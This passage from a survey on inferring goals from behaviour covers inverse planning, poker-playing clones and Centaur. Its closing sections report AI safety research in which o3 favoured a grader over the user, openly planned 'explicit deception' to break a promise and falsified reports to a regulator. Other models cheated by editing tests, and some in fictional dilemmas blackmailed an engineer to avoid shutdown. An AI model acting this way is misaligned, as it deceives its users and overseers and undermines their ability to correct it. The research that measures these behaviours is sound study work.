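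A second experiment, with 160 people, included a case in which two rules of thumb conflict. Lee takes a bag with X and one other sweet, and turns down two bags that each contain two sweets. Rachel takes X alone and turns down two single sweets. Lee gave up more sweets, which suggests that Lee likes X more, but Rachel's bag contains only X, which suggests that Rachel does. The rules don't specify which consideration matters more. The Bayesian model slightly favours Rachel, and so did the participants on average.

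The third experiment tested whether people expect others to always choose what they like best. In some of the eight comparisons, one person had made a choice once and another had made the same choice several times. We would learn nothing new from a perfect maximiser's repeated choices, because they would be the same every time. But suppose that someone who slightly prefers X takes it 60% of the time and someone who strongly prefers it takes it 90% of the time. One choice of X then favours a strong preference over a slight one by 1.5 to 1, and three in a row favour it by about 3.4 to 1.

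A model of perfect maximisers predicted a tie in all eight comparisons. The 30 participants saw a difference in every one, in the direction that noisy rationality predicted, so they did not expect people to be perfect maximisers.

The choosers in Jern and colleagues' experiments and the walkers in Evans and colleagues' were hypothetical, so nobody could check whether the participants' inferences were correct. These experiments are good evidence about how people interpret each other's choices, but a program that agreed with the participants perfectly could make the same errors. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

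### Learning the errors from data

In all these models, a researcher decides in advance what kinds of mistake people make, and a wrong choice can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that attributed the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

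Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's planning errors from examples. They represented a person's way of planning as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. Once the network has learned how someone plans, a program can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's policy matches what the person did.

Learning how a person plans from their behaviour requires that they plan in the same way across similar tasks. Researchers must also either know the true rewards in some of the tasks or assume that the person is close to optimal. In the first case, Shah and colleagues trained a network to model the person's planning on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

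The researchers tested this on 12 simulated people in randomly generated grids. Some planned perfectly, some gave in to nearby rewards, some planned around that weakness, some were short-sighted, and others were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type had a consistent version and a noisy one. To score the inferred rewards, the researchers computed the best plan for those rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it earned. They also measured how well each method predicted the person's moves after the walls changed.

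| Method | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choices | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Errors learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Errors learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Errors learned with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
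| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the errors earned about 7 to 10 percentage points more than assuming noisy rationality. But the network was only an approximate planner, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation lost more than the learning gained. Their results support this for the six people without noise, biased or not. For them, the exact planner earned between 87% and 99%, compared with 81% to 92% for the network that had learned from known rewards. When the choices were noisy, the exact planner earned between 9% and 92%, while the network never earned less than 79%.

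Assuming the wrong bias did little harm in these grids, probably in part because a biased person usually still reached the best square, and knowing that square was enough to plan well. The test is therefore fairly forgiving of this mistake. Ignoring noise, however, could do a great deal of harm.

The last column shows why choosing a method by how well it predicts can be a mistake. The network trained with neither assumption predicted the most moves correctly, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner predicted the fewest moves correctly and recovered the rewards best. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every method's prediction accuracy.

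In a later podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he was surprised that knowing some of the true rewards had helped so little. He had also come to see noisy rationality as a reasonable default assumption, although it tends to make systematic mistakes look like things the person wanted to do.

Filan objected that many human errors come from false beliefs about the world rather than bad planning. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Gong and Zhang (2020) proposed a way to infer both a person's rewards and their beliefs about how actions affect the world.

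In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without a model of planning. They train one network to summarise a person's behaviour and another to predict the reward of any given state from that summary, using examples of behaviour for which they already know the rewards. The method came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and in simulated robot tasks it could learn from very poor demonstrations. In principle, it could also learn from gestures, because the behaviour only has to indicate the goal, not achieve it.

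However, the people it observes later must behave like the ones in the training data. Someone also has to supply the true rewards for each training example. That is possible when an experimenter sets the task, but it is much harder when the person observed is a smoker who wishes to quit.

When researchers know what kind of error a person makes, the error can help reveal the person's preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

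### Language models that write the model

Evans and colleagues had to write their model of the walker by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write such models instead. It takes a description of the situation and some pictures, and generates the rules, the person's possible goals and what the person can see. A separate program uses this output for Bayesian inverse planning.

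In one test, a student walks around a campus looking for lunch and can't see all the food trucks. In another, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The table shows how closely each method's answers correlated with people's average judgements.

| Method | Student's beliefs | Student's desires | Value of packages | Cost of terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
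| OpenAI o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Gemini writes the model and answers | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Gemini writes the model, inverse planning answers | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Giving Gemini a written model of the situation improved its results only when a separate program did the Bayesian calculation. The language models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may need less help. In a set of maze puzzles, o3 already did about as well as the combined method, except when the instructions said that one key could open several doors. In that case, people changed their minds about which gem the player wanted, and o3 matched their judgments less closely than the combined method did (0.52 compared with 0.75).

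These models can represent agents who don't know where things are, but not weak-willed ones, because the method assumes that people pursue their goals efficiently apart from some noise. Ying and colleagues also say the method can't yet handle competition adequately, which would rule out using it for most poker.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses GPT-4o to infer what someone likes to eat. At each step, GPT-4o generates six actions the person might take and estimates how likely each would be under each possible preference. Bayes' rule then combines these estimates with what the person did. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is, given a goal and a belief.

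When inferring people's goals, their relationships can matter as much as their beliefs. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reports that a model has to represent the relationship between two people acting together to explain what observers infer about their goals and costs. The model could also infer the relationship from their actions.

A language model that answers such questions directly may not have a consistent account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tests for this by asking the model to reason in both directions. If the model infers that the walker went to the noodle shop because she wanted noodles and thought it was open, it should also predict that someone with that desire and belief would go there. The paper concludes that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, lacks core features of theory of mind.

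Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as it correctly answered questions about false beliefs. Some of its components tracked whether a representation differed from the present state of the world, for out-of-date photographs as well as beliefs, so the mechanism was not specific to minds. This mechanism could detect that the walker thinks a closed shop is open, but inferring that she wants noodles also requires a model of how her beliefs and desires lead her to choose a route.

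## Language models trained on records of human choices

Waterman's poker program learned from a few dozen corrections, and the first flying programs learned from about 90,000 recorded events. Researchers now often start with a *large language model*, a neural network that has learned to predict text, and continue its training on hundreds of thousands or millions of recorded choices. This extra training is called *fine-tuning*. When the new text consists of situations and the actions people took in them, fine-tuning is behavioural cloning on a much larger scale.

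Ten million bets at £1 would still not distinguish Ada from Ben. But a very large dataset may also contain many more kinds of situation, and the language model has already been trained on a great deal of text in which people explain their choices. It might therefore learn some of the reasons for the choices as well as the choices themselves.

### One professional's poker decisions

In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters to play Spin & Go, a fast online poker tournament for three players. They used records of 320,000 decisions from 8,800 games played by Maugin, who was a professional in this format from 2018 to 2020. The records included Maugin's private cards. Each decision became a line of text that listed the positions, chips, cards and bets so far, and the model learned to output what Maugin did next.

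The researchers then trained this copy on 270,000 hands from a *solver*, a program that calculates play close to an equilibrium. They mixed in 50,000 of the original hands so that the copy would retain what it had learned. In the table, a *big blind* is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes.

| Version | Whose decisions it had to match | Exact matches | Matches within half a big blind |
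|---|---|---|---|
| After cloning | Maugin's | 80% | 84% |
| After the solver's hands | Maugin's | 79% | 83% |
| After the solver's hands | The solver's | 72% | 78% |

The first two rows measure how well the model imitates one person, and the third measures how close it comes to equilibrium play. No imitation could score 100%, because Maugin, like Dan, sometimes played the same hand differently.

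The decision tree that copied Dan never bluffed, but this copy of Maugin did not become too timid in the same way. When Maugin bet, the copy predicted a check about a quarter of the time, but it also predicted bets in many situations where he had checked, so it bet almost as often as he did in the test (3,439 times, compared with his 3,564). These totals don't show how many of the bets were bluffs, or whether the copy would bluff less often if the bets were smaller.

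Maugin and Cazenave also had the cloned version play Slumbot, a champion program for two-player games in which each player has 200 big blinds. Spin & Go players start with only 25. The clone lost heavily at first because it kept betting all its chips. In a pot of 10 big blinds, an all-in bluff of 15 breaks even if the opponent folds 60% of the time, but an all-in bluff of 190 breaks even only if the opponent folds 95% of the time. Maugin's records had no examples with 200 big blinds, and the clone played as if it still had a small stack.

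The researchers used a hand-written rule to replace these huge bets with moderate ones. The copy then won 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 30,000 hands, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 26.3. It was probably the better player, though perhaps only slightly, and the result depends on both the copy and the rule. The version that had also learned from the solver did not play Slumbot, but it beat the cloned version by 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 7.2, with 25 big blinds each. Maugin and Cazenave describe its absolute strength as unknown because it has played neither people nor programs that specialise in Spin & Go.

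The Slumbot match was the only test far outside the recorded situations, and the copy failed it until someone who understood the problem intervened. The goal also changed, because Slumbot plays to win chips, while Maugin was playing to win tournaments, where doubling your chips does not double your chance of winning. Since the stacks and the goal changed together, the match can't show whether the copy had learned anything about what Maugin wanted.

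### Explanations in a professional style

One could also train a model on explanations. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* after testing eight language models from 2024 and 2025 without special training. All eight lost to the solver CFR+ at Leduc hold'em, the six-card game. Some of their reasoning was wrong. In Texas hold'em, for example, GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand when it had about a 60% chance of winning. A smaller model correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

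The researchers fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on about 5,000 examples. Each example contained an action from CFR+ and an explanation written by a language model in the style of a professional player. They then trained the model with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good actions. Another language model scored the explanations from 0 to 2. The table gives the results for Leduc hold'em, with chips won or lost over 100 games.

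| Training | Strategic reasoning | Factual accuracy | Action fits reasoning | Chips against CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
| Rewards based on the solver | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 | −55.0 |
| Cloning, then rewards for winning | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −103.5 |
| Cloning, then rewards based on the solver | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34.0 |
| Cloning and rewards, with a solver to consult | Near 2 | Near 2 | Near 2 | −3.0 |

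Cloning doubled the score for strategic reasoning, while rewards without cloning left it unchanged. The model in the third row lost more chips than the untrained one, even though its explanations scored almost twice as high for strategy. A hundred games are too few to measure small differences in chips reliably. The scores for style are also somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues used the same three measures to choose the training examples.

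A deeper problem with treating these explanations as reasons is that CFR+ chose each action by calculating regret, and a language model then wrote something a professional might say about it. Waterman's trainer at least justified its own advice. A model that learned perfectly from the new examples would be very good at writing professional-sounding explanations for a solver's moves, whether or not those explanations had anything to do with how the solver chose the moves.

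The last row shows ToolPoker, in which the model consults a solver before each action. The solver returns a recommended action, the chance of winning and the opponent's likely cards, and the model uses them in its explanation. ToolPoker nearly matched CFR+ and beat three other programs. Lin and colleagues attribute its small losses to occasional mistakes in calling the solver.

ToolPoker's explanations can be a good guide to why a call makes sense for someone who wants to win chips. The tests used new deals and opponents, but the goal was always to win chips. If Ben asked for advice at £100, the solver would recommend the call that he doesn't want to make. To account for his dislike of large losses, someone would have to know about it already and change the solver's payoffs.

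### Eight copied professionals

SpinGPT copies one person, whose style may suit some situations better than others. *Team of Rivals* (Shapira, Rom and colleagues, 2026) describes Havoc, a program for six-player Texas hold'em that copies eight professionals separately and learns when to use each copy. Havoc uses small neural networks instead of a language model.

Because the researchers had only about 67,000 decisions, they first trained one network on everybody's play and then adjusted its last layer to fit each professional. The eight resulting copies correctly predicted whether their professional would fold, call or raise 80% to 87% of the time. Professionals fold most of the time, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. In a sample of 1,066 decisions by one player, always predicting a fold would have been right 54% of the time. That player's copy correctly predicted 98% of the folds,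 81% of the calls and only 65% of the raises.

When the copies played each other, the most accurate one did not win the most money. The copy of Player 6 matched 87% of that professional's decisions and won 0.002 per game, while the copy of Player 2 matched 84% and won 0.005. The difference in winnings is small, but it is another reason not to judge a poker program by how often it matches a professional's decisions.

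Another network, the *master*, chooses which copy acts on each of Havoc's turns. Its reward is the money it wins. It switched copies about once in a hand with three decisions and four times in a hand with seven. It used one professional's copy mostly when the chance of winning was low and left another's unused.

Havoc won an average of 0.013 per game in a test that included a copy of Pluribus, a program that had beaten professionals in 2019. The copy lost 0.007 per game. The researchers also ran eight tests in which they trained Havoc without one of the professionals and then added that professional's copy to the game. Havoc earned more than the added copy in seven of them. All these opponents were programs, so the results don't show how Havoc would do against the professionals themselves.

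Havoc can use a professional's style without an explanation of it, because the master only has to learn when that style tends to make money. Shapira and colleagues set making money as the goal and never changed it. In principle, they could give the master a different reward, such as one that penalises large losses, and it would learn to prefer the more cautious copies. That would adapt Havoc to Ben's goal but still not reveal any professional's own goal.

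### Programs that predict rock-paper-scissors

Language models can also write the rules that rule induction once produced. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the AlphaEvolve system to find short programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors.

The human data came from an earlier study in which 411 participants made 129,087 choices. Each game had 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, or *bots*. Players gained 3 points for a win, lost 1 point for a loss, and got nothing for a tie. Wang and colleagues then had four language models play the same bots and collected 90,000 choices from each model.

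1. It began with a program that gave each move a probability of one third.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposed a change to the code.
3. A computer fitted the program's adjustable numbers, ten at most, to some of the games and measured how much probability it gave to the actual moves in others.
4. It also measured how complicated the code was.
5. The better programs became the starting points for further changes.

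The researchers held back half of the games from the search to use in a final test. On people's moves, the best program did about as well as a neural network and clearly better than a standard type of model from behavioural game theory. The predictions were still far from certain. According to the summary *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, on Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves the program for that model scored 0.507 and the program for people scored 0.476, while guessing would score 0.333.

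Wang and colleagues analyzed the simplest programs that predicted nearly as well as the best. All of them estimate each move's value from past results and keep some record of the opponent's habits. The program for people records only how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash record what the opponent tends to play after each move, and the one for GPT-5.1 looks two moves back.

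Suppose a bot repeatedly plays rock, paper and scissors in that order. It plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one, but recording which move follows which soon does. A player who doesn't notice the order can still gradually learn which replies win. This difference may explain why the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 found winning patterns sooner than people did and won more often overall.

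Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, without claiming that they show how the players decide. The program for people uses one set of numbers for all 411 participants, so it may not describe any one of them.

Even if a program fit the data perfectly, we still wouldn't know what its parts mean. The program for people uses a record of the opponent's moves to weight different past results. Wang and colleagues interpret this record as a forecast of the opponent's next move, but it could also be a memory of recent moves that triggers a habit without any forecast. Armstrong's warning about labels also applies to the names in the code, which can't settle the question because a language model chose them after being told to act as an expert in behavioural game theory.

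One could test the two interpretations by telling players that the bot will now make its moves in reverse order. A player who had been predicting its moves could adjust at once, while one relying on habit would have to learn again.

Changing the payoffs would test whether a program represents the player's goal. Suppose ties now earn 3 points and wins earn nothing. The program that predicts Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves uses a table of the original payoffs in its code to choose a reply to the opponent's expected move. It would keep predicting winning moves, although Gemini itself might play for ties as soon as it read the new rules. Because the code is readable, a researcher could correct the table and see whether the program then predicted Gemini's moves. Such a correction would be harder to make in SpinGPT.

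Wang and colleagues varied the payoffs for the Gemini 2.5 Flash program only by multiplying them all by ten. The program's score fell slightly, from 0.491 to 0.462. This shows that the program works at higher stakes, but the best move in every situation stayed the same, so the experiment did not test changed goals.

### Ten million choices from psychology experiments

The largest attempt to predict people's choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, and trained the model to predict only the participant's responses.

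The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing, then also tested the models on experiments that were not in the training data. The table converts the scores into the typical probability that each model assigned to what a person did.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
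| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

In the second row, participants repeatedly choose one of two vehicles, each of which usually goes to a particular place, and then look for treasure there. The vehicles were spaceships in the training data and magic carpets in the new story. Suppose a carpet goes to its less usual place and the participant finds treasure. A participant who simply repeats what worked will take the same carpet again, but one who thinks about where the carpets go will take the other, because it is more likely to go there.

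The specialised model did badly with three options partly because it had to use settings from an experiment with two. Centaur's results are still much stronger evidence than a test on new participants alone, because they show that it can predict choices when the story, the number of options or even the subject changes. Binz and colleagues report good results in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

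Changing the story from a carpet journey to a spaceship journey doesn't change the goal, because participants are still looking for treasure. None of these tests asked participants to pursue a different goal in a familiar task.

Centaur can also help researchers find a readable rule. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible rule: people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. A rule that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability fitted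 the choices as well as Centaur did.

The new rule improves our understanding of people's choices because anyone can read it, but it still describes only what they choose, not why. A participant may follow the most reliable expert because they believe that expert's ratings, or because they look at that expert's rating first. Telling participants that the expert had become unreliable would help distinguish these reasons.

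### Changing the instructions

Critics have asked whether Centaur uses the description of the task at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They changed its input in three ways:

- they removed the instructions but left the record of what happened in each round;
- they removed everything except the participant's choices;
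- they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

Without the instructions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It also did so when told to output J, although a model that obeyed would have predicted J every time. When given only the choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data. They also found that it did significantly better with the original text, so it was not ignoring the context completely.

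A program can do better than guessing in such tests without knowing what the options are or what the person hopes to gain. Suppose someone has two options and repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that knows only this habit will give their actual choices a typical probability of about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the test with the letter J, Liu and Ding changed the instructions that Centaur received, but the choices it had to predict came from people who had read the original ones. If the record shows a participant pressing both I and J, a sensible observer would also stop expecting J every time, so ignoring the false instruction was the right way to predict these people. The result shows that Centaur can predict choices without the instructions when it has a record of earlier ones, but it doesn't show that Centaur would fail to predict people who had been told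 to press J.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu come closer to separating the effect of knowing the task from the effect of seeing earlier choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when it was not given the task, but in other tasks it did worse than them when it had no record of earlier choices. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from patterns in the order of people's choices.

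The original Centaur study partly answers this criticism. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make every choice itself, so that it could not pick up a real participant's habits from earlier choices. In a game with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 versus 52.8) and explored the less familiar machine to a similar extent. In the spaceship task, some of its simulated participants repeated what had worked, some took account of where the spaceships went, and others mixed the two, as people do.

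These simulations make it likely that Centaur has learned more than how to continue a sequence, but they don't show that it makes choices the way people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that the spaceship task is meant to identify the processes behind people's choices and can't be scored simply by counting correct answers. But researchers infer those processes from choices, and a program could produce the same pattern of choices through a different process. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

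Part of the dispute is about what a model of the mind should do. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, from Helmholtz Munich, where Centaur's lead researchers work, presents the model as combining explanation with prediction. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is moving towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Binz and colleagues are more cautious than the institute, and say that the next step is to turn the model into a unified theory. Centaur's predictions may help with that, as they did with the product ratings, but they are not yet such a theory.

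A fairer test of whether Centaur represents people's goals would need new data from people. One of Liu and Ding's four tasks would suit this test well. Participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens and learn from experience which kinds grow best. An experimenter could then tell half of them that they would now earn points for the trees that grow worst. People who understood would start planting the trees they had been rejecting. If Centaur predicted this reversal from the new instruction, before seeing any of the new choices, it would have used the goal to make its prediction. If it predicted that they would keep planting the same trees, it would have learned their habits but not their goal.

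## Telling apart the goals an AI system might have

A language model's goal can be as hard to identify from its behaviour as a poker player's. But researchers can make several copies of a model, teach each copy something different, and compare what the copies do, which they can't do with a person.

### Helping the user or pleasing the grader

Companies train many language models with reinforcement learning. An automatic *grader* scores the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a model has to repair a program, and the grader runs tests on the result. If the tests check what the user wants, a model whose goal is to help the user and a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader will both repair the program so that it passes. Even a million such tasks would not distinguish these models, just as a million £1 hands would not distinguish Ada from Ben. But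 if one of the tests contained a mistake, the first model might point it out, while the second might write a faulty program to pass it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second model *reward-seeking*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has simply learned to write good programs can earn high scores without being reward-seeking.

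Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes reveals their goal. A user asked one version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but the prompt also showed that a grader would reward even ones. In its reasoning, the model explicitly set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal the goal, though. In tests, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

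Stating the grader's preference in the prompt has a different weakness, because the model may think the statement is a test. One model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it would have acted just like a helpful model.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before they gave it any tasks.

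1. They chose a matter of style with no right answer. In the programming language Python, for instance, you can build a list with an explicit loop or with a one-line *comprehension*.
2. They chose two parties, such as the grader and the people who use AI coding tools.
3. A language model wrote about 4,600 invented documents on each party's preference, including memos, news articles and academic papers. One set might explain that graders give higher scores to comprehensions, and the other that users prefer loops.
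4. They trained one copy of the model on both sets, and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each one used comprehensions.

The documents described what each party liked but never what AI models did, because a copy that read about other models' behavior might have imitated it. The table shows how three invented models would behave.

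| Model | Comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions if the preferences are swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Has a habit and ignores both | 90% | 90% | 0 |

An earlier version of the method failed because it changed beliefs about only one party. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and started using comprehensions. A helpful model could likewise use them because it took the grader's preference as evidence of what users wanted. Teaching the model that the two parties disagree removes this explanation. Alice's call fitted opposite goals because the observer didn't know what she believed about Bob's cards, whereas here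 the researchers choose the model's beliefs.

They measure the gap in log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

Δ = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature and the other party opposes it) − logit(rate when the preferences are swapped)

A model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time can't increase its rate by more than five percentage points, however strongly it follows the grader. In log-odds, a rise from 95% to 98.1% is as large as one from 50% to 73%.

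If the model is noisily rational, we can say more exactly what the gap measures. Let *h* be the model's habit, *w*_G the weight it gives to the grader's preference and *w*_U the weight it gives to users'. The log-odds of a comprehension are *h* + *w*_G − *w*_U for one copy and *h* − *w*_G + *w*_U for the other, so

Δ = 2(*w*_G − *w*_U)

The habit cancels out, so the gap shows which party has more influence, but not how much either has. Weights of 3 for the grader and 2 for users give the same gap as weights of 1 and 0, but a model with the second pair ignores users. Training two more copies on documents in which the grader and users agree would reveal the sum of the weights, which together with the gap determines each weight.

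To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, to favour the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to favour users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned that way. Still, the comparison between users and the grader matters most for detecting reward-seeking, and this result suggests that a small gap between them is not strong evidence.

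### Four stages of o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) two at a time, which gave six pairs. For each pair, they trained six copies of each version, one for every combination of three matters of style and two opposite sets of beliefs. This made 36 copies per version, or 144 in all. They gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

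As training went on, the average gap in favour of the grader grew against every other party, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the later versions had merely absorbed the documents better, the gaps between the other parties should have grown too. The increase in the grader's advantage was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on some others, including a set of ordinary programming exercises.

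In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then must either break the promise or leave the job unfinished. For this task, the researchers also taught two copies of the model different beliefs about honesty. One learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the gap between them, calculated from the percentages.

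| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator. In one run of the promise task, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as a serious failure. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out.

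As a side effect, reading either set of documents made the early version break its promise less often, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat at programming by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that the training seemed to have affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than test editing.

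The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. They also assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs.

The method also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means, for instance to avoid changes to its goals. A different change of belief might distinguish them, because a model that wanted approval only to avoid such changes would have no further reason to please the grader if it learned that its training had ended for good.

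### Inferring a language model's reward

Højmark and colleagues had to list the possible goals in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning can search for a reward function without such a list, and *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies it to language models to reconstruct the goals of their training.

The mathematics of a common training method shows how much we could hope to recover. The company starts with a model *π*₀ and trains it to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty of strength *c* for moving away from *π*₀. If *x* is a prompt and *y* an answer, the best possible result of this training is

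*π*(*y* | *x*) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*c*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is noisy rationality with a starting point. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *c* ln(*π*(*y* | *x*)/*π*₀(*y* | *x*)) + *c* ln *Z*(*x*)

Suppose the original model gives a polite answer 20% of the time and a rude one 80% of the time, and training reverses these figures. The polite answer has become four times as likely and the rude one a quarter as likely, so the polite answer's reward must be higher by *c* ln 16, or about 2.8*c*. An observer who had only the trained model and assumed plain noisy rationality would infer a difference of *c* ln 4, half the true value, because they couldn't account for the original model's tendency to be rude.

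Even with both models, the observer can't compare answers to different prompts, because *Z*(*x*) is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt. The observer also can't tell how the reward is divided among the words of an answer, because potential shaping can move it from one word to another without changing any choice. Real training stops short of the best possible result, so the inferred differences in reward between answers are only approximate.

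A more serious difficulty is that the formula assigns the helpful model and the reward-seeking one the same reward function if they give every answer the same probability during training. That function may correctly give a high reward to working programs, but it doesn't show whether the model writes them for the user or for the grader. To tell the two models apart, an IRL program would need data on their choices under different beliefs about the grader, which Højmark and colleagues' copies provide.

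### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

Developers face the reverse problem. They know what goal they want a model to have and must decide what to show it. A record of good actions might teach the model only to repeat those actions, just as a driving model trained by imitation learns to turn right at one particular intersection.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training for Claude, Anthropic's language model. Earlier research put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, and models from several companies sometimes did so. The paper uses three such tests, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, after further training. A *token* is a word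 or part of a word.

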